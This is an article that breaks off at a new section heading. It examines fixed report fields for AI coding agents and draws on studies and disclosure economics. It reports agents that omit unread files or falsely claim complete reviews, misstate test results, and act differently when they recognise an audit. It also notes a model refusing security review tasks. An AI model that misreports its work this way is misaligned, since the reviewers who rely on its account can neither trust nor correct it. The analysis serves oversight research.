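# Mandated report formats that expose omissions by AI agents and assistants

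## What is a mandated report format, and what is it meant to reveal?

A mandated report format is a fixed set of fields that an AI agent must fill in at the end of every task, whatever the outcome. A basic version has four fields: what the agent checked, what it did not verify, what failed, and which alternatives it discarded. The fields are meant to show gaps in the work to someone who did not watch it happen.

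Here, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. It opens files, runs programs and uses the results to choose its next step. The software keeps a transcript, which records the agent's tool calls, their results and its messages in order. OpenAI's *Prompting*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, uses the word "thread" for much the same thing and defines it as a user's prompt plus the model outputs and tool calls that follow. When the agent stops, it writes a report, its own account of what it did. The reviewer is whoever reads that report and decides whether to accept the work, usually a person but possibly another program.

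### Why reviewers read the report and little else

Few reviewers read an agent's transcript, although they could. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe developers who hand off a task and return to a report without having followed the work, so the report becomes their primary account of what the agent changed and established. The companies that sell agents encourage this habit. OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex lists watching the agent step by step as a beginner's mistake. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, its own coding agent, describes stepping away entirely as one of the normal ways to work. Anthropic also concedes there that people who stay to approve each command are just clicking through by the tenth approval.

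The length of the runs makes this hard to reverse. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, autonomous runs can last for hours, and the final message is a returning user's "first look" at any of the work. Other programs depend on the report too. An agent that resumes the work in a new session starts from the records of the old one. Yang and colleagues point out that an automated evaluator that credits stated success without checking further will reward the report rather than the work.

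### An invented run

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to correct the date handling in 40 files of a program. The agent first tries converting every date to a single time zone, but drops the idea when existing tests fail. It then starts swapping in a different date library and abandons that before testing anything. It settles on a third fix, and by the end it has opened 31 of the 40 files. It then runs the program's 212 tests, of which 209 pass and 3 are skipped, and reports, "Done, tests pass."

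Here is the same run in the four fields, next to what a reviewer can get from the free-form report.

| Field | A true entry for this run | What "Done, tests pass" gives the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | Opened 31 of 40 files; started 212 tests, 209 passed | Tests passed, number unknown |
| Not verified | 9 files never opened; 3 tests never ran | Nothing |
| Failed | The first fix made existing tests fail; no failures in the final test run | Nothing about the first fix |
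| Alternatives discarded | One time zone for all dates (broke tests); a new date library (dropped untested) | Nothing |

In the report "Done, tests pass", "tests pass" is hard to fault, since no test failed in the last run, but whether "Done" is false depends on the definition used. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents folders of files to review and compared each final response with the files whose content had reached the agent. When coverage was incomplete, they recorded an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an omission if it neither disclosed the gap nor claimed full coverage, and an overclaim if it explicitly claimed a complete review. If the same standard is applied to fixing files, then for an agent that did not get through all 40, "Done" would be an omission and "I went through all 40 files" would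 be an overclaim.

Yang and colleagues instead count a report as unfaithful if it makes any claim that goes beyond what the agent's records establish. By that measure, 37% of the 435 reports they sampled were unfaithful. Claims of success that the records don't support are the most common type in their collection of disputed claims, so "Done" would probably count as unfaithful.

The narrower sense of "omission" is more useful for thinking about forms. An omission is a gap in the work that the agent neither mentions nor denies. An overclaim is a statement that the agent did work that, according to the transcript, it did not do. A form mainly addresses omissions. It can't prevent an agent from writing "40 of 40" when the true count is 31, but the agent has then made a claim that anyone with the transcript can refute, instead of leaving the gap unmentioned.

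### What each field is for

In the "checked" field, the agent states how much of the requested material it examined. This scope statement reveals partial coverage that could be mistaken for full coverage, but only if it includes a denominator. "Opened 31 of 40 files" shows that nine were left unopened, which "opened 31 files" would hide. The verb also matters, because a file can be counted after very little reading. Smyth and colleagues deliberately used a lenient measure that counted a file as touched once a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. On that measure, a count of 31 could reflect 31 careful readings or a text search that returned one line from each file.

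The "not verified" field should list the parts of the request that the agent did not cover, in this case nine files and three tests, and any claims elsewhere in the report that the agent inferred but never tested. Without these limits the list would be endless, because the agent also hasn't tried the program on a leap day or on a customer's computer.

The "failed" field is for errors, failing tests and attempts that did not work. A free-form report tends to omit failures that the agent worked around, because the final state looks clean. In the invented run, the agent's first fix broke tests, but the last round of tests had no failures, so the agent could write "none" with some justification. The form's designer has to decide whether the field covers the whole run or only its final state.

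The "alternatives discarded" field is meant to show how much selection went into the result. In a free-form report, a fix that passes on the third attempt looks the same as one that passed on the first. The field overlaps with "failed", since agents often discard what fails, and the time-zone fix appears under both headings. But the agent dropped the new date library without testing it, and without this field the reviewer would not know that the agent had considered it or why it was dropped.

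Some fields will have no true substantive answer in some runs. A form therefore needs escape values, which are permitted answers such as "not checked" or "insufficient evidence". Without them, the agent has to leave the field blank or make something up.

### Why a fact goes missing

A gap in a report can have quite different causes, and a form does not help equally with all of them.

Sometimes the agent knew the fact and left it out. "Knew" here means only that the fact was in the material the agent was working from. For example, the test program printed "3 skipped", the line went into the transcript, and the agent wrote "tests pass". Smyth and colleagues separate this kind of misreport from hallucination because an overclaim is judged against tool records the agent already has, whereas a hallucination is judged against the input or knowledge of the world. They make no inference about intent,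 and the distinction doesn't need one. The nine unopened files are a slightly less clear case, because no line of the transcript lists them. The agent would have to compare the 40 files in the request with the 31 it opened, and a field that requires "how many, out of how many" gives the agent a reason to do the subtraction.

In other cases the agent did not know about the problem. Perhaps one of the nine files contains a wrong date, and nothing in the transcript relates to it, so no report field can reveal it. Yang and colleagues describe a real case in which a user reported missing tables in a database. The agent added code to create them and asserted that the tables would now exist when other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only when challenged, and found that it threw away every block of database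 commands because each block began with a comment. The agent could not have named that bug in a "not verified" entry, but if it had not tried the restart itself, it could have used the entry to tell the user so before the user relied on the fix.

Delegation adds to this sort of ignorance. Many agents hand parts of a task to subagents, which work separately and send back summaries. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The main agent may then fill in every field without hiding anything itself and still pass on a subagent's omission.

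An agent may also leave something out because nobody asked about it. The user in the invented run wanted correct dates, not a history of the attempts, so an agent that doesn't mention its two abandoned fixes has arguably done what a considerate colleague would do. A mandated form has its most direct effect in this case, because it includes the missing question. Even then, the agent may not answer fully. Smyth and colleagues prompted agents to report how they had scoped their review, so any agent that didn't mention unread files in those tests left out something relevant to the question.

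### What vendors ask agents to report

Vendors' guidance for 2026 models contains parts of such a form, mostly as sentences that developers can paste into an agent's instructions. Anthropic's guidance covers unverified and failed work most fully. For long runs with Fable 5, it recommends telling the agent to check each claim against a tool result, state what it has not yet verified, include the output when tests fail, and mention any step it skipped. The company reports that this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its testing, even on tasks designed to elicit them. It gives no figures, and a drop in fabrication would not show whether omissions also fell.

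*Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's guide for the next version, warns that users may see a final message that covers only the last step of a task. It suggests a self-contained closing recap of what the agent found, what it did and what comes next. If one part of the task is blocked, the agent should finish the rest and state exactly what it left out and why. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, includes stricter wording for agents that handle payments or figures other people rely on. Such an agent may say it made a check only if a tool result showed it, and must state plainly if it skipped a required one. The same guide has a sample file for tracking tests across sessions, with the values "passing", "failing" and "not_started". The file is the agent's working record, not a report to the user, but it has a value for work the agent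 has not begun.

Much of the advice concerns evidence. Anthropic wants Claude Code to show test output, the command with its result, or a screenshot, rather than merely assert success. Anthropic's training course *Give Claude a feedback loop* turns this into a standing rule for the agent's instruction file, which tells the agent to run the tests before reporting a task complete and to show the output. In the invented run, that rule alone would have shown the user the three skipped tests, though the user might not have noticed them, and it would not have revealed the nine files.

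OpenAI gives less attention to the content of the report. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends that a short answer keep the conclusion, the evidence for it, any material caveat and the next action. It also warns developers that a final message can lack a required field or caveat even when the program behind it returned the right records. *Using GPT-6* sets no reporting fields. One of its sample prompts discourages unsolicited disclaimers about hypothetical risks, and another tells the model not to add what it won't do or what will remain unchanged. These prompts are meant to reduce wordiness and needless requests for approval, but an agent that applied them broadly would have slightly more reason not to mention files it never opened.

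In Google's tutorial for its Antigravity coding platform, the agent produces three fixed documents: a task artifact, an implementation artifact and a walkthrough artifact. Real Python's *Google Antigravity* explains that users can inspect such summaries independently of the low-level logs. Judging by their names, none of the three is meant for recording what the agent left undone. *Verify the work*, a tutorial by the individual practitioner Flavio Copes, comes closer to the four fields. Its sample completion report has labelled lines for the change, the evidence and a negative case (an input that the program should reject), and the tutorial advises saying what you didn't check.

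Discarded alternatives are the details most likely to be left out of reports to the user. Anthropic's Fable 5 guide includes an instruction that tells the agent not to narrate options it won't pursue in messages to the user. Yet in the Fable 5.1 guide, Anthropic wants the model to record the approaches "raised, tried, or set aside, and why" in the summary it writes to continue a conversation that has grown too long. The model's next session would therefore have a record of the two abandoned date fixes, but the user who has to approve the work wouldn't be told about them.

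Most of these instructions also tell the agent to mention a step only if it skipped it. If a report written under such an instruction mentions no skipped steps, the reviewer can't tell whether there were none or the agent didn't follow the instruction. A mandated field must have an entry in both cases, and software can check for one. Claude Code lets developers attach a script that blocks the agent from ending its turn until a check passes, though it lets the agent stop after eight blocks in a row. Such a script could reject a report with an empty field, but it is much harder for a script to establish whether the entry is true or relevant.

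Under the form, the agent that opened 31 files can complete the line "not verified" in several ways. It can write "9 files, 3 tests". It can write "none", which is false. It can also write "behaviour on older operating systems", which is true and fills the field but tells the reviewer nothing about the nine files. If it leaves the line blank, the reviewer can at least see the gap and may be entitled to assume the worst. Does the form make an agent's silence informative, or does the agent only switch from choosing what to leave out of its report to choosing what to put in the fields?

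## How often do AI agents leave gaps out of their reports?

Agents that cover only part of the requested material usually don't tell the user, even when asked how they did the work. Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models on OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The agent left at least one file unopened in 774 runs and disclosed the gap in 152 of them.

### How OverclaimBench works

Each of the five tasks asks for a one-page brief on a folder of files. In three tasks, the folder contains code or configuration files, and the agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews a company's infrastructure configuration (100 files), or decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the other two, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off or turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan for its next round of work.

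Unlike some earlier tests of agents' honesty, which used broken tools or missing files, OverclaimBench gives agents working tools and all the files. The largest folder takes up 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) among the eight proprietary models tested, so when one of these agents leaves files unopened, it has stopped early rather than run out of room. The researchers could not rule out an effect of context limits for the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

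The proprietary models were three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each ran in its vendor's command-line program, while the open-weight models all ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three code tasks on security grounds, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers also planted one to four serious defects in each folder, 15 in all. One is a fraud alarm with its response switched off, and another is a nightly backup that reports success while failing. Before the test, the researchers recorded which lines an agent would need to read to find each defect, and confirmed that a model given only the relevant files found it.

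Software checked whether the agent had touched each file, using the lenient one-line rule. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of untouched files and classified each incomplete run as an admission, an omission or an overclaim. The researchers repeated this classification eight times for each run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were between omission and overclaim, so they hardly affect the count of agents that disclosed the gap.

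| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Omitted the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Overclaimed | 409 | 35.9% | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Smyth and colleagues class both omissions and overclaims as "misleading". By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more likely to disclose it when they left files out.

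### What an answer about scope was worth

Every prompt in OverclaimBench asked for a scope statement, so its figures are more relevant to mandated formats than a study of unprompted prose would be. But the agent did not have to give a count out of a total or list what it had left unread, and nothing rejected a vague answer. OverclaimBench also had no comparison group without the request, so the results can't show whether asking helped.

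A reviewer could infer little from a report that mentioned no unread files. The agent had touched every file in 366 of the 988 runs with such reports (37%), compared with 32% of all runs. For GPT-5.6-luna the two figures were 23% and 22%, so a report that admitted no gap was almost no evidence that there wasn't one. For Opus 5, which admitted gaps more often than any other model, they were 52% and 39%.

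The models also mislead in different ways. Grok 4.6 did not mention the gap in 54 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 8, whereas Opus 5 made 36 false claims and no omissions. A field that required "how many files, out of how many" would force Grok 4.6 to replace a vague answer with a number, though that number might be false. The field's effect on Opus 5 is less clear, because that model already gives definite false answers to a looser question. Across all models, omissions account for 213 of the 622 misleading reports, about a third. The rest are false statements that a reviewer could already refute with the transcript.

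Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and claimed to have read them all. Even in the top row of the table, the agent read fewer than half of the lines in 17.8% of the 366 runs.

### What the reviews missed

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, which suggests that the files they skipped were not all unimportant. Most misses occurred when an agent had not read all the evidence for a defect. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and only 2% of the others.

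The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the planted errors were also harder to find, so this doesn't show that candid agents work worse. Candour is still a poor guide to the quality of a review, though users who are told about a gap know to keep looking. The 1.8 figure also mixes easy and hard tasks, so it is better read as a sign that overclaims hide real defects than as a measure of how much harm they do.

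Even an honest scope statement would not have revealed the 342 defects missed in runs that touched every file. Smyth and colleagues investigated some failures of this kind by giving models a single faulty proof and asking for the usual sign-off. Models that approved the proof had restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently describing the expected argument rather than the one in the file. They also reported checking the proof line by line. An agent that makes this mistake has nothing to list under "not verified", because its own account has no gaps.

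The 80% figure applies to long and rather tedious reviews. The researchers used large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they caution against applying the rates to agents' work in general. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. But the true rates would be higher if models overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching.

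### Delegation improves the work more than the report

Smyth and colleagues tested one obvious remedy, getting the agent to read more, in 1,200 further runs with the six Claude and GPT models. The prompt required the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents in half of the runs and prohibited this in the other half. The tasks were otherwise identical.

The reviews' average file coverage rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects they reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the runs that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

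Despite that increase, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600, because the number of incomplete runs fell from 342 to 195, so a user would have been better off with delegation. The number of runs with an admitted gap fell from 66 to 12. Overclaims roughly halved, from 207 to 98, while omissions rose from 69 to 85.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
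| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Incomplete runs | 342 | 195 |
| Admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Omitted the gap | 69 | 85 |
| Overclaimed | 207 | 98 |

The rise in the misleading share came from the Claude models. The GPT models were already misleading in over 90% of their incomplete runs without subagents, and delegation did not significantly change that.

With delegation, a gap was less likely, but the report almost never mentioned one when it existed. This matters to a reviewer whatever the reason. It does not show that delegation makes agents less honest, because the incomplete runs with subagents may differ from those without them, and the main agent may be unknowingly passing on a subagent's omission.

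### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied everyday work rather than designed tasks. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each session where they could, and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and a second verified the labels. The researchers did not label a claim unfaithful solely because it lacked a test.

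In all, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. When the researchers could not tell from the surviving records whether a claim was faithful, they left it unresolved and kept the report in the total, so the true share could be higher.

The 37% from Yang and colleagues is consistent with the 80% from OverclaimBench, which covers only incomplete runs. Across all runs, 55% of OverclaimBench reports were misleading. The definitions also differ. Yang and colleagues would count a wrong explanation of a bug, which OverclaimBench ignores, but not an unmentioned gap in a report whose statements were all supported. Their 37% is therefore mostly evidence about false or inflated statements, and doesn't directly estimate how often agents leave things out in ordinary use.

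The researchers used a different sample to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. They started with 1,221 cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in an earlier analysis of coding sessions, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded the point. This gave 339 claims they could classify, some in more than one category.

| Type of unfaithful claim | Claims | Share of 339 |
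|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count or test result | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

In the largest group of overstated-success claims (110), the agent said something was complete when an identifiable part of it was missing. These claims are the nearest equivalent to the unread files in OverclaimBench. In another 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour that the program did not provide under some condition the promise covered. In 56, it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

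These proportions depend heavily on what users notice. Overstated success could be over-represented because a developer who clicks a button and gets an error will complain, but may never find out that a plausible explanation was wrong. Both samples also come from early adopters who chose to log their sessions in public repositories (shared stores of code), and sessions whose results they threw away may have left no log. The figures may not hold for company software or for agents doing other kinds of work.

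### Why passing tests can accompany a false report

Many of the false reports in this collection came from agents that had done real work. In one case an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes awaiting approval. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had uploaded the result elsewhere. The tests could not have detected this because they checked the code, not where it was uploaded.

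Agents also leave gaps out when they checked a different version or a simpler setting than the one they report on. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that listed the previous version. Another tested a plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the program hung when the user tried it.

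In each of these cases, the agent could have filled in the "checked" field truthfully and even attached the output. The false claim was that the check established the outcome the user cared about. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest a better report, in which the agent would state that initialization with a mock client had completed but startup in the real program still had to be checked. The statement about startup is a "not verified" entry, and it would have been useful to the user before the program hung.

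When an agent doesn't write such an entry, the user has to deal with the consequences later. After a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than half an hour. The recorded time leaves out the gaps in which the user read the reply and tried things out, so it doesn't measure human effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions, though some of that was probably annoyance at broken software rather than at the report. Nobody has a comparable figure for the false claims that users never caught, which may well have done more harm.

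### Do newer models do better?

The models in OverclaimBench are no longer the newest. OverclaimBench tested Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic released the second update since that model, Fable 5.2, on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model, and recent cards describe progress.

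According to Digital Applied (2026), a website that went through the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic asked models to summarize a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, reports that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it completed a task, but the summary of that card gives no rate.

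Fable 5 was dishonest in under 5% of summaries on Anthropic's test, but in OverclaimBench it misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs (75%). The two tests differ in several ways, but one difference seems especially relevant to report formats. The sessions in Anthropic's test contain failures, and a failed test leaves an error message in the record, while an unopened file leaves no trace. If that explains the contrast, recent models may already fill in a "failed" field quite well but still be unreliable when filling in a field for how much they checked. No experiment has compared the two fields directly.

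OpenAI's evidence for its newer models is less specific. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6-sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That figure covers misbehaviour in general, so false claims of completion could have fallen by more than half or not at all. Astra also scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. The newsletter Transformer quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who does "not find it encouraging" that specific misbehaviours went from high rates in GPT-5.6 to about zero in Astra. A near-perfect score on a known problem is weak evidence about problems the developer did not test for.

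Models may also behave better in an audit because they recognize it as a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's analysis found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that Anthropic barely estimates the size or even the direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. Until someone does, a low rate of false reports in a developer's own audit is hard to generalize to ordinary use. None of these figures measures how often Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra falsely claims to have completed a task.

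### A possible cause in training

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. Developers train a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and reinforcing those that score well. If the grader sees only the final report, an agent that read 60 files and convincingly claimed 100 can score as well as one that read all 100. An agent that read 60 and said so might score worse than both. This hardly matters on easy tasks, where doing the work takes about as little effort as claiming to have done it, but on long, dull tasks the claim takes far less effort than the work.

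This idea has two versions. In one, the grader can't tell whether the agent finished the task or only claimed to, and the agent learns to satisfy the grader. In the other, the training tasks are so easy that agents always do what they report, so training never separates the habit of finishing from the habit of reporting that the task is finished. A developer might be able to fix the first problem just by giving the grader access to the transcript. Fixing the second would also require training tasks on which agents are tempted to stop early.

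Some evidence suggests that training can reward models for false claims of success. OpenAI said its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. Neither case tested scope statements, and Smyth and colleagues did not test them either.

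OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Perhaps the training on impossible tasks did not generalize to tasks that were merely long. In some runs, the agent may simply never have compared the files it had opened with the files in the folder. That could explain why a report missed a handful of files out of 221, but not why an agent that opened one proof claimed 240.

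## When does saying nothing tell the reviewer something?

A report that mentions no gap is good evidence of complete work only if agents that leave gaps usually disclose them. Under some conditions, readers can get agents to disclose gaps just by assuming the worst of any that keep quiet. Economists call this argument unravelling and developed it for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

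### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he could have charged more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they treat an unlabelled box as empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

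The steps are easier to see with fewer possibilities. Suppose an agent has to review 100 files and is equally likely to have opened 25, 50, 75 or all 100. It can prove its count without extra work, and it reports whatever gives the reviewer the highest estimate of how many it opened.

| Agents that keep quiet | Reviewer's average estimate after silence | Quiet agents that would gain by proving their count |
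|---|---|---|
| All of them | 62.5 files | Those with 75 or 100 |
| Those with 25 or 50 | 37.5 files | Those with 50 |
| Those with 25 | 25 files | None |

The agents with the best counts disclose them, which lowers the reviewer's estimate of those that stay silent, so the agents with the next best counts disclose too. This continues until the reviewer knows every agent's count, including that of the agent that disclosed nothing.

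Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several facts about a product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. The mathematics also allows an outcome in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only useless ones. Milgrom sets it aside as unnatural, because a sensible buyer wouldn't ignore precise information. That outcome seems less far-fetched when a reviewer approves an agent's work whatever the report contains, and the agent therefore gains nothing by disclosing.

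### What the argument requires

Grossman limits the argument to claims that an outsider can check at negligible cost, such as a diamond's weight. He excludes a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", mainly because nobody can say what "best" means. An agent's statement that it "opened 31 of 40 files" can be checked easily, but "reviewed the code thoroughly" has the same problem as the doctor's claim.

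He also assumes that sellers tell the truth. He justifies this partly by arguing that when checking is free, an honest seller would guarantee his claims, so buyers would give a claim without a guarantee no more weight than silence. A reviewer who applied this rule to an agent's report would give no credit for the sentence "I read every file" unless evidence came with it. That would have been sensible in OverclaimBench, where agents often made that claim falsely.

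For goods whose quality is too hard to describe or verify, Grossman considers a warranty against a visible event, such as a car breaking down. A seller who refuses to offer a full warranty arouses the same suspicion as one who leaves the box unlabelled. An AI agent has nothing to lose under a warranty, but the company that sells it does.

If disclosure is even a small burden, some agents will stay silent. Suppose an agent's count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 files, and proving it is as bad for the agent as having the reviewer's estimate drop by five files. Agents with fewer than ten files would then stay silent. The reviewer would estimate that silent agents have five files on average, so an agent with eight would raise its estimate by only three if it proved its count, which is less than the burden of proving it. An instruction to keep the final message short could create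 this kind of burden.

Milgrom acknowledges a more demanding assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as each fact about the product. Otherwise, a buyer who hears ten true facts can't tell whether the salesman is holding back an eleventh. The assumption is fairly realistic for an agent's file coverage, since software could compare the files in the transcript with those in the folder. But if the agent considered an alternative and never acted on it, the transcript may contain nothing to check the report against.

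The reader must also be able to respond in small steps. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, show that unravelling can stop early if the reader has only a few possible responses, and many reviewers have just two, accept or reject. In one of their examples, changed here from a seller to an agent, the agent's coverage (the share of files it opened) is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the reviewer accepts the work if expected coverage is at least 75%. Every agent that has opened more than half of the files proves only that. Their average coverage is 75%, so the reviewer accepts all of their work. An agent with 95% coverage has no reason to prove more, because its work is already accepted, and an agent with 55% would be rejected if it revealed its exact coverage.

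Full disclosure is still possible in this example. If a more suspicious reviewer rejected anything short of proof of 75%, agents above that level would supply it. But Shishkin and colleagues show that the theory no longer guarantees this outcome. When the reviewer has only two possible responses, the outcome depends heavily on what proof the reviewer demands.

### When the agent may have nothing to disclose

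Unravelling also fails if the reader isn't sure the sender has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold things like earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, and a manager without one can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no forecast.

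Suppose again that a folder holds 100 files and every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, but one agent in four never compares the files it opened with the files in the folder and so has no count to report. The others know their counts and can prove them. The reviewer can no longer treat silence as zero, because some silent agents opened most of the folder. The reviewer's estimate for a silent agent settles at about 33 files, and agents that know they opened fewer than that say nothing. Half of the silent agents then never counted and opened 50 files on average, while the other half know their counts are low and opened about 17 on average. The average for the whole silent group is about 33, which matches the reviewer's estimate, so no agent gains by changing its behaviour.

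The calculation works for other proportions too. Let *p* be the share of agents that never count, and *t* the cutoff below which informed agents keep quiet, as a fraction of the folder. The silent group contains a share *p* of all agents, averaging one half, and a share (1 − *p*)*t*, averaging *t*/2. The average of the whole group has to equal *t*, which gives

*t* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

If *p* is zero, the cutoff is zero and no agent gains by staying silent. But the cutoff rises quickly as *p* increases. When only one agent in a hundred never counts, informed agents with fewer than about nine files can still stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones.

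A free-form report makes gaps easy to hide, since an agent that never checked for gaps can write the same report as one that found a gap and didn't mention it. Agents with complete coverage often say nothing about it either, because vendors mostly ask them to mention only the steps they skipped. Their silence matters because unravelling starts with the best agents. If an agent that opened all 100 files writes only "Done", it improves the reviewer's opinion of the other silent agents.

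### What a required field changes

Now suppose the form has a line for the number of files opened and the total number of files. An agent that opened every file writes "100 of 100", so a blank can no longer mean that the agent had no gap to report. A blank visibly breaks the instructions, and the line should also lead more agents to count before they finish.

The uncertainty in Dye's model could return if the form accepts "not counted" as an answer. Agents with low counts could choose that entry to pass as agents that really hadn't counted, as they previously could by staying silent. How suspicious the reviewer should be depends on the field. Counting files only requires comparing two lists, so "not counted" is a poor excuse. "Not tested on a customer's computer" is far more believable, because the agent may not have had access to one.

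A written "none" also differs from silence because it can be false. Grossman separates laws against lying from laws that require disclosure, and he counts a seller who says nothing as truthful. If three tests never ran, an agent that reports only "tests pass" could still satisfy a rule against lying, but one that writes "Not verified: none" could not. This helps a reviewer only if they, or their software, check the report against the transcript.

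Grossman's result can also be used to argue against mandatory forms. If buyers are rational and proof is free, sellers disclose everything voluntarily, and a disclosure law adds nothing to a law against lying. A form is worth having only where some of his conditions fail. Several fail with coding agents, but a form corrects only some of these failures. It establishes that someone asked the question and required an answer, but it doesn't prove the answer or make the reviewer more sceptical.

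A form can also restrict the agent's choice of what to disclose. Fishman and Hagerty (1990) show in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* that when a party can prove some but not all of its information, rules limiting its choice sometimes make the disclosures more informative. Milgrom analyses a salesman who faces no such rules and a buyer who can take in only a few of his facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the sceptical buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those he reported.

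In a hypothetical case, an agent runs ten checks, each with an independent 50% chance of passing, and the report has room for one result. If the agent picks the most favourable result, it can report a pass unless all ten checks fail, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. A reviewer who sees a pass therefore learns almost nothing and should still expect about five of the ten checks to have passed. If the form specifies in advance which check to report, a pass raises the expected number to 5.5 and a failure lowers it to 4.5.

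With only two checks, however, letting the agent choose which to show would give the reviewer a better estimate, on average, than a fixed check would, because the agent would show a failure only if both had failed. Fishman and Hagerty's "certain circumstances" is therefore an important qualification. Still, agents on long tasks usually have far more than two things they could mention. A field headed "not verified" leaves most of the choice to the agent, whereas "files not opened" and "tests skipped" leave much less but are irrelevant to some tasks.

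In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues had senders try to influence a receiver with verifiable evidence picked from a larger pool. The results fit the theory's main qualitative predictions and suggest that selective disclosure is a larger problem than outright concealment. If the same is true of agents, a form that only eliminates blanks would leave the larger problem in place.

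### Do readers assume the worst?

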